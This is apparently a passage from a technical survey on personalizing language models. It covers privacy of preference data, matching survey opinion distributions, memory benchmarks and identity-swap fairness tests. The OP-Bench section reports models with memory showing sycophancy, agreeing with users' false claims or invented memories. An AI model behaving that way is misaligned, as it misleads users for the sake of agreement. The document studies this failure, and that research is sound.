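A provider might store a user's choices, an embedding computed from them, or a written profile. All three can reveal facts that the user never mentioned. Suppose 20 percent of users are religious, and religious users choose a faith-based answer to a question about grief 60 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for everyone else. After two such choices, the probability that a user is religious is 90 percent. Deleting the choices wouldn't prevent this inference if the provider kept an embedding that predicts them.

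FSPO's written descriptions make this kind of inference visible. One persona was a 53-year-old woman in North America with a popular travel blog. From her choices, the model described someone who valued human connection, nature and sustainability, and who appreciated Sylvia Plath's poetry. The description left out her age, sex and region. It also ranked personal growth above material wealth, although the persona valued long-term financial security. Users can find and correct mistakes in a written profile, which they can't do with an embedding. One example with an invented person can't show how accurate such inferences are.

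An assistant can also reveal a correct fact in the wrong setting. If it learns about a user's illness while planning meals, the user may want it to remember the illness for the next recipe but not mention it in a letter to an employer. Protecting the training data doesn't prevent this failure, since the assistant is supposed to have the fact. A test should count both improper disclosures and useful facts that the assistant failed to use, because an assistant that remembered nothing would pass a test that counted only disclosures.

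### Protecting one choice or a whole person

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about protected data from an algorithm's output. With a privacy budget of ε, changing the protected data can multiply the probability of any output by at most exp(ε). Many methods also allow a small probability of exceeding this limit. Item-level privacy protects a single comparison, while user-level privacy protects everything one person contributed.

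Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* why user-level protection requires more noise. A simple way to protect a choice is to flip it at random, keeping the true answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−ε)), where ε is the privacy budget. If ε is 3, this keeps 95 percent of answers. But if a person makes 50 choices, the effects of changing all of them multiply, so each choice can use only a fiftieth of the budget. The method then keeps only 51.5 percent of answers, barely better than guessing. If the true choices are close to evenly split, the 50 protected choices together contain only about one eighteenth as much information as one protected choice from someone who made only one.

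Zhang and colleagues' method averages the training signal from each person's choices, discards people whose averages are far from the others, and adds noise to the rest. Averages over many choices vary less from person to person, so less noise can hide any one person's contribution. But the discarded people may be those with unusual tastes, who are already the hardest to serve.

The test of this method used Reddit summaries, with 1,800 users and 50 labels per user. (The users were probably artificial groupings, since only 40 annotators in the usual version of this dataset labeled at least 50 pairs.) With ε at 8, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 63 percent of the time. With ε at 3, the figure was 39 percent, so private preference training had made the model worse. But an ε of 8 offers little formal privacy protection, because it allows the probability of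 an output to change by a factor of almost 3,000.

These figures concern a model that everyone shares. For a personal model whose output other people can see, strong protection removes most of the personalization. In the earlier example, two equally common types of user choose a detailed answer with probability 0.9 and 0.2, or 0.55 on average. User-level privacy allows the output to change the odds between the types by at most a factor of exp(ε), however many choices the user makes. For a user of the first type, the prediction can rise to at most 0.87 if ε is 3, 0.71 if ε is 1, and 0.57 if ε is 0.1, which is close to the pooled average. A developer could avoid this by applying differential privacy only to the shared parts of the model and fitting the personal weights on the user's own device.

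A policy trained from a private reward model needs no further noise, provided its training uses no other private data. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) uses this approach and proves that privacy adds a separate error to the usual one from limited data. On HH-RLHF, the method did better than earlier private methods. But that dataset doesn't identify annotators, so it can't be used to measure how much performance would be lost by protecting all of one person's data.

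### Keeping the data local

In federated learning, participants train copies of a model on their own data and send only the updated parameters to a server, which averages them. *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) used this method to train a model that predicts how groups answer survey questions. For groups outside the training data, its predictions scored about 4 percent higher than those of a centrally trained version.

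The researchers also report 46 percent faster training, but they compare 634 federated rounds with 1,180 central epochs, and each round included six local epochs. The federated version may therefore have used more computation, which could also explain its higher score. Each participant was a whole survey group, so the test provides little evidence about the drawbacks of federated training for individuals with only a few choices each. Keeping data local also does not guarantee differential privacy, because an attacker may be able to infer sensitive information from the shared parameters.

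*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) avoids sending parameters. A server sends a policy's answers to the groups, and each group returns a reward between 0 and 1 for how closely an answer matches the group's predicted opinions. The method keeps a running average h of each group's rewards and weights the group in proportion to exp((1 − h)/0.1). Two groups with averages of 0.8 and 0.6 would get weights of 0.12 and 0.88. When the groups' current rewards are nearly equal, the method uses a plain average instead. It improved the worst-served group's score by up to 28 percent compared with always using a plain average.

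Rewards can still reveal opinions. Suppose a question has two answers, and the reward is 1 minus the difference between the predicted and actual share of people who say yes. If the policy predicts 0 percent and a group returns a reward of 0.3, the server can calculate that 70 percent of the group said yes. This may be harmless when the group is a country, but if it were one person, the reward would reveal that person's answer.

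## Comparisons with opinion surveys: matching a population's answers

Opinion surveys record how common each answer is in a population, so researchers use them to test distributional alignment, meaning how closely a model's answer frequencies match the population's.

### Reading a model's answers and measuring the gap

Suppose a city asks residents whether they favor more car-free streets, and 40 percent strongly favor them, 30 percent favor, 20 percent oppose and 10 percent strongly oppose. To compare a language model with the residents, researchers first need the model's distribution over the four answers.

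Researchers can estimate a model's distribution of answers to a survey question by labeling the answers A to D and reading the probability of each letter as the model's next token. If the letters have probabilities of 0.18, 0.45, 0.18 and 0.09, dividing each by their total of 0.90 gives 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Researchers can also ask the question many times and count the answers, or ask the model to state the percentages.

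Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, which equals the share of probability that would have to move to make them identical. Wasserstein distance multiplies each share by the number of steps it has to move along the answer scale.

| | Strongly favor | Favor | Oppose | Strongly oppose | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | – | – |
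| Model 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Model 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both models put 0.2 too little probability on "strongly favor". Model 1 puts the missing 0.2 one step away and Model 2 puts it three steps away, a difference that total variation does not measure. Researchers often divide the Wasserstein distance by its largest possible value, here 3, which gives 0.07 for Model 1 and 0.20 for Model 2.

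### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used 15 Pew Research Center polls to build OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 questions with the answers of 60 American demographic groups. The paper read answer distributions from the token probabilities of nine OpenAI and AI21 Labs models, and scored each model's match with human answers as 1 minus the normalized Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. On most topics, the models differed from the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Prompting a model to answer as a member of a group improved the match only modestly.

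Models tuned on human feedback matched the public less well than untuned ones, and their answers were closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. OpenAI's untuned davinci scored 0.77 for both very conservative and liberal respondents, while the tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.66 and 0.72. Some of this drop probably came from text-davinci-003 concentrating its probability on one answer, as when it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent. But the untuned models' scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that gave equal probability to all four answers about car-free streets would score 0.83.

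In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. They compared one Anthropic model's answers with each country's using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of answers on a scale. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't make its answers most similar to those of speakers of those languages.

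Asking the model how someone from a particular country would respond moved its answers toward that country's, but sometimes produced a stereotype. About 31 percent of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, and 42 percent said it is acceptable. When asked how a Russian would answer, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 74 percent and "acceptable" a probability of 0.5 percent.

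### How the reading method changes the result

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three ways of getting a distribution of answers from the same models. It used token probabilities, percentages the model stated, and a sequence of 30 answers the model wrote as if sampling from the group. The test covered 100 questions from each of the two datasets and a new survey of people's interest in 235 books. The table gives the average total variation distance between the models' answers and people's, so lower is better.

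| Model | Token probabilities | Sequence of 30 answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Anthropic Opus | – | 0.325 | 0.226 |

Giving every answer equal probability would produce an error of 0.363. GPT-4's token probabilities therefore did much worse than an even guess, although its stated percentages did much better. Flattening its token probabilities reduced the error to 0.273, so much of the problem was overconfidence. Flattening helped little for Llama 3. The sequences also contain sampling noise, and even 30 draws from the true distribution would have an average error of 0.115.

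The 2023 findings are based on token probabilities, so they are better evidence of how models answer survey questions than of what models can report about public opinion.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found the same gap in GPT-4o. When they told it to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it chose A in all 200 attempts, though it described the distribution correctly. On 100 OpinionQA questions, the pooled answers of 100 personas had a total variation distance of 0.46 from the survey results, compared with 0.22 when they asked the model once for the percentages. They also repeated some persona-question pairs 50 times each, and the model gave the same answer every time for 57 percent of those pairs. Each persona specified only six demographic attributes, and real people who share them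 would vary more.

### Why training concentrates answers

When β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is small, preference training can make a majority's answer far more common than the majority itself. The starting model also affects the result. For two answers, the formula for the ideal policy becomes

odds of A under the trained policy = odds of A under the starting model × (odds of A in people's choices)^(1/β)

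Suppose 60 percent of choices favor A, giving odds of 1.5 to 1. If the starting model gives A 80 percent of the time, the policy gives A 86 percent of the time even when β is 1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this bias "preference collapse" and shows that replacing the Kullback-Leibler penalty with related measures doesn't remove the bias.

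*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proposes splitting the penalty into two parts, one that encourages varied answers and one that keeps the policy close to the starting model. With weights of 1 on the first part and 0.1 on the second, a policy trained from the starting model that favors A 80 percent of the time would give A 63 percent of the time. With the ordinary penalty and β at 0.1, it would give A more than 99 percent of the time.

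Annotators may add to the concentration. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that they favor responses that untuned models give higher probability, even among equally correct responses. A reward model that fit their choices perfectly would therefore still score conventional text higher. But the paper also found that supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate examples) can leave a model with too much or too little variety, depending on the model and the data.

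Experiments by Jang and colleagues in 2026 suggest that preference training is only one cause. The researchers told models to sample from five simple distributions and measured the total variation distance between the samples and the target. For OLMo-2, the error was 0.24 before post-training, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For Mistral-7B, the error rose from 0.20 to 0.45 after post-training that included no RLHF. These are small open models, and the strongest assistants of 2026 may behave differently.

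### Training on survey answers

In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) leave the language model unchanged and train a separate small transformer to predict a group's answers. At each training step, they pick a group and randomly split its questions into examples and targets. The transformer receives the group's answer shares for the examples and learns to assign higher probability to the group's shares for the targets. It receives each question and answer as an embedding from the language model, so its input can hold many examples.

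The data covered 22 American groups from OpinionQA and 14 countries from GlobalOpinionQA, with some groups held out for testing. On average, the method beat the best alternatives by 7.1 percent on the American groups and 8.4 percent on the countries. It can adapt to a new group without retraining, but the group has to answer some questions first. The transformer only predicts opinions, so developers would have to use its predictions as a reward to change what the language model writes.

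Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, train the language model itself on a dataset called SubPOP. It has 3,229 Pew questions for training, none from the polls used in OpinionQA, and 133 questions from the General Social Survey for testing. Each training prompt contains a question and names one of 22 groups. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the group's answers to the model's:

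loss = sum over answers of p(people) × log(p(people) / p(model))

This loss heavily penalizes a model for giving very low probability to an answer that people choose. If 10 percent of a group chooses an answer and the model gives it a probability of 0.001, that answer alone adds 0.46 to the loss. The table gives normalized Wasserstein distances, averaged over questions and groups.

| | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
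|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-2-7B, best prompt | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama-3-70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3-70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled survey respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

For the four models tested on OpinionQA, these distances are 32 to 40 percent lower after fine-tuning, although the paper gives the upper figure as 46 percent. All the test questions were new, and the General Social Survey comes from a different organization, so the model evidently learned more than Pew's style of question. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B closed 47 percent of the gap between prompting and resampled respondents for groups that appeared in training, and 45 percent for age groups, which did not. The fine-tuned model also used the group's name, since its predictions matched a group less well when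 the prompt named people with a very different level of education. The untuned model showed no such pattern.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including opinions, ratings, poems and random numbers. Each training sequence describes a source and lists many outputs from it, such as one person's survey answers. The model learns to predict each output from the description and the earlier outputs, and the loss counts only the outputs. For the first output, the best prediction gives each possible output a probability equal to its true frequency. For later outputs, the best prediction also uses the earlier ones.

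The Spectrum Tuning experiments covered three models and seven datasets from sources outside the training data. Compared with the original pretrained models, Spectrum Tuning improved the match to the population's answers in 10 of 21 comparisons, made no significant difference in 10 and worsened it in one. The instruction-tuned versions did worse than the pretrained models in 20 of the 21. On GlobalOpinionQA, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (lower is closer) for Gemma 3 12B was 0.077 with Spectrum Tuning, 0.094 for the pretrained model and 0.270 for the instruction-tuned one. Pretrained models put about half of their probability on valid answers, compared with over 90 percent after Spectrum Tuning.

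The three versions of Gemma predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey with similar accuracy (42.6, 42.1 and 40.4 percent). But the instruction-tuned version's confidence differed from its accuracy by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 0.6 points after Spectrum Tuning. The method therefore mainly improved the model's estimates of its own uncertainty. Spectrum-Tuned models usually did worse than instruction-tuned ones on general tasks, so they aren't ready to replace an assistant.

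### What a good match can hide

A model can match a population's answers exactly and still be wrong about every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two equally large groups, in which 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other choose a particular answer. A model that swaps these shares has a total variation distance of 0 for the population and 0.6 for each group. The population's error can never exceed the weighted average of the groups' errors, so a model that is accurate for every group is also accurate for the population.

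A model can also have a low error for a group while leaving out an opinion that some members hold. If a group splits 70, 20 and 10 percent across three answers and the model predicts 70, 30 and 0 percent, the total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten would choose.

Prompting a model with a group's label can lead to stereotyped answers. In a study by Meister and colleagues, models told to answer as Democrats were asked how likely they were to read a given book. They answered "very likely" 25 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for real Democrats. Supplying the group's real answers to five similar questions reduced this gap considerably, so a little data about a group improves a model's answers more than the group's name does.

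Survey percentages are also estimates. If half of a group holds an opinion, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for a random sample of 1,000 members and 7 points for a sample of 50. In the SubPOP tests, resampling the respondents produced a distance of 0.013 for people aged 65 or over and 0.043 for people who hadn't finished high school. A model's error of 0.05 would therefore be close to sampling noise for the second group but not for the first.

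A model that matches a population's answers on multiple-choice questions may not match them in conversation. On the question about sex between unmarried adults, the Anthropic model gave "depends on the situation" a probability of 67 percent, but its written answer added that it doesn't have personal beliefs on such issues. Meister and colleagues note that models can express different opinions in open-ended text and often refuse controversial questions, and that nobody has established the usual wording for open-ended questions.

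### Whether an assistant should match a population

Sorensen and colleagues argue that accurate estimates of people's preferences help AI systems serve more people. A system that acts for a user could proceed when it is justifiably confident about what the user wants, and ask when it isn't. Suh and colleagues want to use predicted opinions to pilot surveys and identify groups that need larger samples, without replacing human respondents. Some preferences are also about a distribution itself. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives gender balance as an example.

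Santurkar and colleagues offer OpinionQA as a probe and warn against optimizing for it indiscriminately. Matching some groups would mean reproducing racist views, and steering a model toward a group's opinions could worsen polarization. Meister and colleagues add that people could use such steering to spread misinformation or to persuade others. They also doubt that the predictions are good enough for social science. Nobody would base a survey's results on crowdworkers' guesses, and on two of their datasets those guesses had an error of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages.

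These arguments mostly concern different uses. Researchers studying a population need the whole distribution, but a person who asks an assistant for advice receives one answer, which shouldn't depend on a random draw. It would be more useful for the assistant to state the percentages accurately when they are relevant. Current models already do this better than they sample answers in those proportions.

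## Benchmarks of prompting: profiles, memory and retrieval

An assistant can adapt to a user without any change to its weights when the developer puts text about the user in the prompt, next to the question. Assistants with a memory usually work this way, because one model can serve everyone and a new fact can take effect at once.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the resident who uses a wheelchair tells an assistant so in January and asks for three-line answers. After the conversation, a memory system uses a language model to extract such facts and store them as short notes. It may also merge the notes into a summary of the user. When the resident asks in June whether the city should expand car-free streets, the system finds the notes most similar to the question, often by comparing embeddings, and adds them to the prompt. After the model answers, the system stores new facts and revises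 old ones.

Several different failures can spoil the answer, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish them:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Forgetting | The notes leave out the wheelchair, so the resident gets a generic answer |
| Retrieving the wrong fact | The search returns a note about the resident's car repairs, because it also mentions cars |
| Using a true fact where it doesn't belong | The resident asks about a tax form, and the answer brings up the wheelchair |
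| Following an outdated preference | The resident has joined a planning committee and now wants detail, but still gets three lines |

### Raw history, summaries and value profiles

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared three kinds of text about a user: the person's earlier ratings, their demographics, and a value profile, which is a description of the person's values that a language model infers from the ratings. For each kind, they fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B to predict ratings and tested it on people outside the training data. They measured how much the text reduced the prediction loss compared with a model that had no information about the person. If the loss were 0.60 with no information, 0.50 with the ratings and 0.53 with the profile, the profile would keep 0.07/0.10, or 70 percent, of the usable information in the ratings.

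Four of the datasets were large enough for firm comparisons, covering opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments. A person's earlier ratings were the most informative, and profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70 percent of the information in those ratings. Demographics added little except on OpinionQA, where political affiliation predicts many answers. On the opinion and toxicity data, assigning each person to one of eight shared profiles worked about as well as writing a profile for each person, so a provider might be able to store less about each user.

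A summary can also leave out what matters. In the Pets data, where simulated users prefer either cats or dogs, an untrained summarizer described one user only as liking short, factual information. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) introduced PLUS, which trains the summarizer to write summaries that help predict the user's choices. PLUS alternates between training the summarizer, which turns a user's past conversations into a summary, and training a reward model, which uses the summary to predict which of two responses the user chose. The summarizer's reward is the negative of the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss. If a summary that mentions cats leads the reward model to score the chosen response 2 points above the other, the summarizer's reward is −0.13. If a summary leads to equal scores,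 the reward is −0.69, so reinforcement learning makes summaries like the first more likely. The earlier *RLPF* (2024) kept the predicting model fixed and rewarded summaries that helped it predict the user's next activity.

The table gives the percentage of choices that a small reward model predicted correctly when given different information about the user. The UltraFeedback users are simulated, as in the tests of variational preference learning.

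| Information about the user | UltraFeedback, two qualities | UltraFeedback, four qualities | PRISM, seen users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pooled model) | 58.1 | 53.5 | 59.8 |
| Past conversations in full | 59.6 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| Untrained summary | 59.9 | 56.9 | – |
| Trained summary (PLUS) | 69.4 | 62.1 | 62.9 |
| The user's true preference | 69.1 | 70.6 | – |

Untrained summaries did about as well as the full conversations, so training the summarizer mattered more than summarizing. This fits the finding that untrained value profiles lose some information. The gain over the pooled model was 11 points with two simulated qualities but only 3 with real people. All the personalized reward models did poorly on unseen PRISM users.

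Nam and colleagues also put the summaries in GPT-4o's prompt. For unseen PRISM users, the resulting responses beat GPT-4o's default responses 72 percent of the time. However, a reward model, rather than the users themselves, judged the responses. It was trained with the users' survey answers as input. In a trial with human participants, discussed later, prompting lost to a generic model.

A questionnaire can supply a profile without inferring it from past conversations. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used 959 Americans' answers to a standard 57-item questionnaire that measures 19 values, and kept the 152 most varied profiles. A language model wrote the 1,501 requests for advice, each meant to make two values conflict.

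The method puts only the relevant values in the prompt. A classifier gives each value a relevance of 0, 0.5 or 1 for the request, and the system multiplies this by the user's score for that value, measured relative to the user's average. If a user scores 0.9 on security, 0.6 on achievement and −0.4 on tolerance, and the relevance of these values is 0.5, 1 and 1, the products are 0.45, 0.6 and −0.4. The system then prompts the model to favor achievement and security and to give tolerance less priority.

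A language model then rated how strongly each answer expressed each value. The average correlation between the user's ranking of the relevant values and the ranking in the answer was 0.13 both without personalization and with demographics, 0.29 with all 19 values in the prompt, and 0.37 with the selected ones. Adding a trained adapter for each selected value raised the correlation to 0.52 but lowered the rated quality of the reasoning from 3.81 to 3.41 out of 5.

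The relevant part of a user's information can therefore be more useful than all of it. The effect on human readers was small, though. They rated the presence of the selected values at 4.62 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.44 for ordinary answers. The study also didn't test whether people found advice that matched their own profile more helpful. All the methods worked worst for people who put power, status or achievement first, perhaps because the model's default advice tends toward caution and care for others.

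### Searching the record

LaMP, a benchmark from 2024, was an early test of whether language models can use a person's own documents. LaMP-QA, from 2025, applies the idea to questions that need long answers. It covers art, lifestyle and society, and uses each user's earlier questions as the profile. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 1 by how well it covers the points the user wanted.

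The simplest system searches the profile with the user's question. Amirizaniani, Salemi and Zamani (2026) argue in *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context* that this often leads to superficial personalization. The user's occupation may matter to a question about losing weight because it indicates how active they are, but a note about a desk job has few words in common with the question. In their method, PR², the model writes its own search queries, such as "occupation", receives up to three documents for each, and can search again before answering. The model is trained with reinforcement learning, which samples five answers to each training question and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

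With Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 0.378 with no information about the user, 0.393 when the system used the question as its search query, and 0.526 with PR². Search-R1, an earlier method for training models to search, reached 0.467. With Gemma 3 4B, searching with the question scored slightly lower than using no information about the user (0.370 versus 0.375). PR²'s score with Qwen2.5-7B fell to 0.467 when each search returned five documents, so more text didn't always help.

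Some of PR²'s gain may not come from personalization. The same language model supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, and the baseline with no information about the user apparently wasn't trained on those rewards. A model trained on the same rewards without access to the profile would be a fairer comparison.

Amirizaniani and colleagues also want the model to search only when personal information helps. They therefore subtract the score of a non-personalized answer, r₀, when deciding how strongly to encourage an answer with score r:

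A = (r − r₀ − μ)/σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the sampled answers' scores. Because r₀ is the same for every answer to a question, subtracting it can't change which answers training favors over others. If two answers score 0.6 and 0.4 and r₀ is 0.5, A is −4 for the first and −6 for the second, so training discourages both, although the first is better than the non-personalized answer. Leaving out r₀ lowered the test score from 0.526 to 0.474, so it evidently affects training in some other way. The model also searched more often as training went on, so there is no sign that it learned to limit its searches.

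### Preferences that change

PrefEval (2025) tests whether a model follows preferences that a user expressed earlier in long conversations. Those preferences stay fixed, whereas user profiles in PersonaMem (2025) evolve. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) point out in *HorizonBench* that neither benchmark offers the outdated preference as an answer option. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show whether the model forgot what the user said or failed to notice a change.

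HorizonBench has 360 simulated users, each with a six-month history of synthetic conversations that averages about 163,000 tokens. One user likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, and then she prefers direct advice. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model has to choose among five answers, including a Socratic one that matches her old preference.

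Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest accuracy of 25 models, 52.8 percent, and ten models scored below the 20 percent expected from guessing. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only the 9.4 percent of candidate questions that five models all got wrong without the history. Comparisons within the test are more informative. On average, models were 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, and 29.2 percent of their wrong answers matched the outdated preference, compared with the 25 percent expected if errors were spread evenly. The pattern held for all 25 models, but it accounts for a small part of their errors.

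Li and colleagues also tested two models from September 2026 on 200 questions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Input to the model | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5 | 63.5 |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0 | 58.0 |
| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0 | 69.0 |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5 | 42.0 |

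Accuracy didn't rise when the prompt contained only the relevant conversations, so forgetting can't explain these results. Accuracy fell when the model wrote notes, even though its instructions were to include changed preferences.

Retrieval didn't help either. Replacing the full history with the results of a word-matching search lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences from 52.1 to 42.2 percent. The search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5 percent of questions, less than the 22.1 percent expected from picking at random. A conversation about a new job has few words in common with a question about being liked. Mem0, a system that stores notes as conversations arrive, left GPT-4.1's accuracy almost unchanged.

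Some of the expected answers are debatable. When people saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority picked the intended new preference on 87 percent of 60 questions.

To decide how often simulated preferences should change, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Before and after a planned event, participants rated six preferences they thought it might affect. Only 17.5 percent of events moved two to five of the six ratings by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Most of these preferences probably stayed much the same, but 59 percent of the benchmark's questions involve a changed preference. An assistant that dropped old preferences after every life event might do well on the test and still be wrong about most users. If the assistant knows only that a user has a new job, asking whether their preferences have changed is safer than assuming they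 have.

Multiple-choice tests also can't show how a model would use a preference when writing its own answer. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) grades open-ended answers over long histories, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. The judge's overall scores correlated with human scores at 0.88.

### True facts in the wrong place

Recall tests don't penalize mentioning a fact too often. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) test for this fault, which they call over-personalization, and divide it into three categories. Irrelevance means bringing up personal details that the question doesn't call for. Repetition means giving nearly the same answer to different questions. Sycophancy means agreeing with the user's false claims, invented memories or moral positions.

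The benchmark is built from LoCoMo, a set of long dialogues used to test memory, with one speaker in each treated as the user. A language model extracted profiles of 20 users, and another wrote questions designed to provoke each fault. For a user who often talks about cooking, one question is about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS. "Baiting" questions relate to the user's interests but still don't call for personal details. Two people reviewed each of the 1,700 questions.

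The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini with different memory systems. Higher scores mean less over-personalization, except in the last column, which measures correct recall on LoCoMo.

| Memory | Unrelated questions | Baiting questions | Repetition | False claims | Average over the three categories | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | 71.9 | 81.0 | 83.1 | – |
| Simple retrieval | 77.6 | 59.0 | 63.3 | 38.6 | 56.0 | 48.7 |
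| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 56.0 | 44.4 | 46.3 | 6.1 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 54.0 | 37.8 | 40.5 | 56.8 |
| MEMOS | 42.7 | 36.6 | 54.7 | 39.2 | 41.9 | 77.9 |

Every memory system lowered the average, by 26 to 61 percent across all the models tested. Hu and colleagues conclude that more sophisticated systems over-personalize more, but Mem0 recalled very little here and still did worse than simple retrieval, so over-personalization isn't only a side effect of good memory. A later section covers the effect of memory on sycophancy.

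The systems retrieved notes even when none were relevant, and the models gave each token of the notes more than twice as much attention as each token of the question. Better search alone wouldn't fix this, because the notes retrieved for baiting questions were similar to those questions.

Hu and colleagues tried five ways of checking or condensing the notes before the model answers. With GPT-4o-mini, the most effective methods, including a simple reminder to consider relevance, raised OP-Bench scores by up to 20 percent but often lowered recall scores, by up to 8.5 percent. Methods that preserved recall raised OP-Bench scores by at most 6.7 percent. Even a 20 percent gain would raise MemU's average only from 40.5 to about 49. However, the score without memory isn't a realistic target, and the repetition score penalizes any similarity between answers about the same interest, including similarity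 a user might want.

A fixed rule is unlikely to solve the problem. *PersistBench* (2026) includes a restrictive instruction to ignore all memories unless an answer strictly requires them, and a permissive one to personalize every answer. An answer to the resident about car-free streets might not consider wheelchairs under the restrictive instruction, while an answer about taxes could mention the wheelchair under the permissive one.

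Newer benchmarks therefore penalize both too much and too little use of memory. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) introduces RPEval, which labels each stored preference by whether it should be ignored, should support the answer or should dominate it. *MemCalib* (2026) measures how much each stored fact influences answers about health, coding and everyday tasks, and compares this with how much it should influence them.

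These labels allow only one right amount of personalization for each question, but one user may find a mention of the wheelchair considerate while another finds it intrusive. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead collects users' own judgments of answers that use their memories in different ways, and trains a reward model on those judgments.

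## Tests that change only the user's apparent identity

A model can adapt to a user without a profile or stored memories by inferring the user's background from how a question is worded. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) calls this implicit personalization and gives the example "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests a brown ball, while "colour" suggests a black and white one.

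In an identity-swap test, researchers keep the request fixed, change a cue to the user's identity, and compare the answers. The cue can be a name, a dialect, a stated background or a passing remark. For example, *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of five-turn conversations on the same topics. In each pair, only one conversation contains remarks about things like food or hobbies that suggest the user's race, gender or age. Each conversation ends with the same request for five films.

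Because the researchers choose the cue, a consistent difference between the answers must be an effect of the cue. A model's answers also vary at random, so the researchers may need several answers to each version. But the test doesn't show whether the change was good or bad for the user, or how the cue worked. The model may have inferred the user's identity, or the added words may have changed the answer in some other way.

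### Names in real conversations

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested six OpenAI models on 1.1 million opening messages from ChatGPT users. They sorted the messages into 66 tasks and generated answers as if the users had different names. The design follows a 2004 experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious job applications. Applications with names like Emily and Greg received 50 percent more callbacks than those with names like Lakisha and Jamal.

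GPT-4o compared pairs of answers, one to a user with a woman's name and one to a user with a man's, without being told which answer went to whom. It judged whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man, or the reverse, would represent a harmful stereotype. Some pairs match a stereotype by chance, so the researchers subtracted the rate of pairs that reversed the stereotype from the rate that matched it. Suppose users ask for projects in "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If women and men each get education projects half the time, a quarter of pairs match the stereotype, a quarter reverse it, and the net rate is 0. If women get them 60 percent of the time and men 40 percent, 36 percent of pairs match the stereotype, 16 percent reverse it, and the net rate is 20 percent.

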